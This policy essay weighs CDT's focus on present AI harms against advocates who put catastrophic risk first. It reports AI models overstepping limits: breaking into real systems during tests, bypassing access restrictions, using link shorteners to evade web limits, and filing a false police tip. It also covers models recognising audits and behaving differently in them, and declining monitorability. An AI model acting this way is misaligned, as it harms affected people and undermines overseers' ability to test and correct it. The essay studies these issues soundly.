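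### Does disclosure change what companies do?

A company can publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway. Critics of transparency rules say this is what usually happens, and that disclosure lets legislators appear to be acting while companies carry on as before.

CDT replies that publication changes incentives. A developer in a hurry will be more reluctant to skip a test if it has to disclose that publicly. Businesses that build products on a model can avoid one that looks dangerous, and advocates and regulators can act on a bad result. These effects are plausible, but CDT's comments offer little evidence of their size. It is easier to show that outside pressure changes what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 developers described how they protect their models from theft, some of them for the first time in response to the index. This doesn't show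 whether any of them protected their models better as a result.

Disclosure has more force when the law holds companies to what they publish. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks and prohibiting materially misleading statements about them. It also bars retaliation against employees who report violations or serious catastrophic dangers. CDT joined a 2025 letter urging Congress to protect AI whistleblowers too. But SB 53's penalties are small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a framework. Enforcing companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise little, unless the law specifies what the framework must contain in more detail than SB 53 does.

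The objection is right that disclosure alone is not enough, and CDT partly concedes this by also asking for incentives and accountability. The harder problem for evidence-seeking policy is deciding when there is enough evidence to act. CDT's comments do not say what level of risk should keep a model off the market, or how much evidence a legislature needs before it sets such a limit. SB 53 has the Department of Technology review every year which models and developers the law should cover, but the review does not require anyone to act on what the reports reveal.

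## Where does he stand toward advocates who put catastrophic risk first?

Bankston has said very little in public about catastrophic risk. Soon after the Lab's launch, he told IAPP that regulators need to "walk and chew gum at the same time", dealing with both existential concerns and the harm AI does now. He added that the focus should also remain on the everyday systems that already affect people's lives.

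He returned to the subject in CDT's May 2024 newsletter, when asked about his hobbies. He said two visions tinged with science fiction, the optimists' utopia and a "Terminator"-style dystopia, were animating different communities in the debate over AI regulation. He was probably not using science fiction to dismiss fears of runaway AI, as people often do, since he applied the comparison to the optimists too and considers the genre good training for thinking through what a technology might do to a society. In his spare time he studies how fiction influences technology, as a fellow at Arizona State University.

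None of this shows how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or how he would divide a limited budget. A person could tell regulators to do two things at once whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or thought the idea absurd.

Bankston does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on frontier models, though he may have done so somewhere obscure. He may have disliked it. Many critics argued that it would damage the development of open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and he was campaigning that year against new restrictions on open models because he thought such restrictions could threaten free speech, competition and security. But state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed to amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". Even someone who firmly opposed the bill for its effect on open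 models could also have believed that the catastrophic risk was real.

### The letter of March 2024

CDT's position is better documented, although mainly in a joint letter. On 18 March 2024, CDT and the research institute Data & Society led 21 organisations in writing to Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, about the new US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The letter, CDT's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), lists Miranda Bogen, and Brian Chen of Data & Society, as contacts and does not mention Bankston. He was a contact for a different letter, on open models, which Raimondo received a week later.

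The signers' argument has four premises:

1. There is strong evidence that AI already harms people, for example through racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary benefits decisions and wrongful arrests.
2. The evidence on existential risk was, at the time, "in many ways speculative".
3. NIST could not afford everything, since Congress had just cut its budget.
4. Methods that identify, measure and reduce today's harms will also work on new ones.

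They concluded that the institute should cover both kinds of risk, and that work on novel risks should not take away from work on existing harms.

The signers' argument depends mostly on the claim about methods. If the claim is true, money spent on today's harms also helps prepare for tomorrow's. Without it, the signers would have to say that today's harms should be funded ahead of novel risks when money is short. Their example was AI that hijacks critical infrastructure, which they thought testing before release and continued measurement could help prevent.

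The body of the letter is conciliatory and accepts that novel risks deserve "some attention". A footnote is much harsher, saying that research on existential risk is often unempirical and that some of it uses discredited methods or skips peer review. Data & Society presented the letter as a response to the focus of some in industry and government on "speculative" existential risks, while CDT's newsletter said only that the groups wanted a broad view of AI safety. CDT may have been milder than Data & Society, but two short summaries are weak evidence for that.

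### What became of the institute

The signers did not get what they wanted. In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), its new tasks were to assess American and foreign AI, look for security threats, and protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

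Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, thinks the neglect of bias began earlier. At its first workshop for the institute, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked that all the groups address civil-society concerns. Instead, the one group devoted to them became a group on safety and security. Oduro is not neutral, since her employer co-led the March letter, but the episode supports the signers' fear that newer risks would crowd out older ones.

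But the change of administration did far more damage, and it also set back advocates of work on catastrophic risk. The Trump administration had little interest in what Vice President Vance called "hand-wringing about safety". Britain kept its institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that it would not focus on bias.

The American centre has apparently changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Two weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", presumably the same body, among its partners.

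### The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Some people who worry about extinction reject the contest between present and future harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help draft and gather signatures for that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the two share root causes. In their view, nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, and competition pushes companies to release systems without enough checks. One of their examples is a system that allocated health care using past spending as a proxy for need. It discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. They fear the same kind of failure in systems that run much of the economy or the armed forces.

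This is an argument for doing both, whereas the argument for putting catastrophe first rests on irreversibility. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool can, at least in principle, sue and win compensation, and the employer can replace the tool. There would be no equivalent remedy after people lost control of a very capable AI system. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the related point that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". A California Assembly committee quoted the passage in its analysis of SB 53.

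Events have since strengthened the argument. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* stated that "Alignment is not solved", meaning that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Companies are nevertheless giving AI agents longer tasks and more autonomy, and the institute found that agents are getting harder to oversee. An advocate can therefore argue that the worst outcome would be permanent, that nobody can rule it out, and that people are losing the ability to see it coming. They can conclude that scarce money should go first to work that will be useless if it comes late.

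CDT would find part of this hard to reject. According to Senator Wiener's office, the governor convened California's working group after vetoing SB 1047. In its 2025 comments to the group, CDT praised it for not treating a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. If that reasoning is right for disclosure rules, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for a research institute's budget.

But irreversibility alone cannot settle the matter. Otherwise, any harm would deserve unlimited money as long as someone could describe it as terrible enough. The probability of the harm must also count, and therefore so must the quality of the evidence.

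### Is the evidence still speculative?

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) introduced an interview with Nate Soares, who warns of extinction, by saying that everybody else had moved on. Over the next few months, people had reasons to return to the subject.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. To check whether the model had acted because it thought it was attacking a simulation, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even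 though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which followed on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, some run by federal, state or local government. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its own web access. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has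 since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

It is no longer fair to call it speculative to say that AI models will get around restrictions on real systems against their developers' wishes. Models have done so repeatedly at a company that puts more effort than most into preventing it.

The October cases are much weaker evidence of a risk on the scale of extinction. Anthropic reports that they had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It found that even in the break-ins, the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Most loss-of-control scenarios require a model that pursues its own aims for a long time and resists correction. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and a list of cases does not show how often such behavior occurs. Still, it published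 findings that embarrassed it, and it is hard to see a long-term plan behind a false tip to the police.

The signers' first premise still holds. Evidence that agents misbehave does not make a biased benefits system less harmful, and the false tip is itself an ordinary harm, since detectives may have to spend time on it.

### Do methods built for present harms carry over?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates by race. She can submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If the tool is a conventional scoring program, it will give an application the same score in the audit as in ordinary use, so the audit measures how the tool treats real applicants.

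This no longer follows if the system can recognise an audit. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut the car's pollution during them. Current AI models can detect tests without anyone programming them to. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 for alignment, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and that effect has been poorly measured. In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum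 LessWrong, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI (2026), compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the gap does not always run in the direction the Volkswagen case suggests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the test's purpose shifted them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

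An audit can therefore overstate a model's risks as well as understate them. An auditor cannot correct for this error without knowing its size, and to measure it she would need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Developers hold those records, and CDT wants researchers to be able to study them.

Other tools are weakening too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. These closely match the testing, "ongoing measurement" and "harm remediation" that the March letter called evergreen. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, models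 increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less information for a monitor that reads it.

The signers were about half right. The practices that carry over are mostly institutional: access for outsiders, incident reports, and the sociotechnical habit of studying the people around a system. The July break-ins happened partly because two organisations misunderstood each other, and no test of the model alone would have caught that. But the assumption that a system behaves normally during a test does not carry over, and replacing it requires research that audits of older hiring software never needed.

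Such research would help CDT with its own work. An employer may now screen applicants with a language model, and a model that recognises a bias audit could make the results unreliable. The March letter predicted that methods developed for present harms would help with future ones, but some methods developed for future harms will have to be used on present ones.

### Where the two camps agree

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two camps both blame competitive pressure and limited accountability, and that they support many of the same policies. On independent testing, for example, Brauner and Chan called for third-party audits of AI companies, and CDT has asked for incentives to let outsiders test models before release.

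On 23 April 2024, five weeks after the March letter to Raimondo, CDT also joined nearly 90 organisations in asking Senate appropriators for the additional $47.7 million that NIST had requested for AI research, standards and testing. The signers of the April letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2024), include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three of the best-known groups concerned with human extinction. Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir also signed, as did seven of the 21 groups behind the March letter, counting CDT.

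Asking for a larger budget is sensible when funding is scarce, and it spared the signers an argument about how to divide the money. The letter does not specify how much should go to bias and how much to loss of control.

CDT was not among the eight signers of another such appeal, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (March 2025), a letter to Lutnick defending NIST's AI work. The signers, mostly industry groups, praised the agency's "light-touch, non-regulatory approach" and accepted a shift towards security. CDT might well have objected to that language, but it may not have been asked to sign.

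Bristow and colleagues argue that the camps still differ first of all in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. The evidence from 2026 could narrow that gap. The other main difference is in values, and incident reports will not remove it. Two people might agree that the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred and still divide NIST's budget differently, because one wants to protect the most people, including future generations, and the other gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. CDT's civil-rights work puts it closer to the second person, though it has never had to publish how it would divide the budget.
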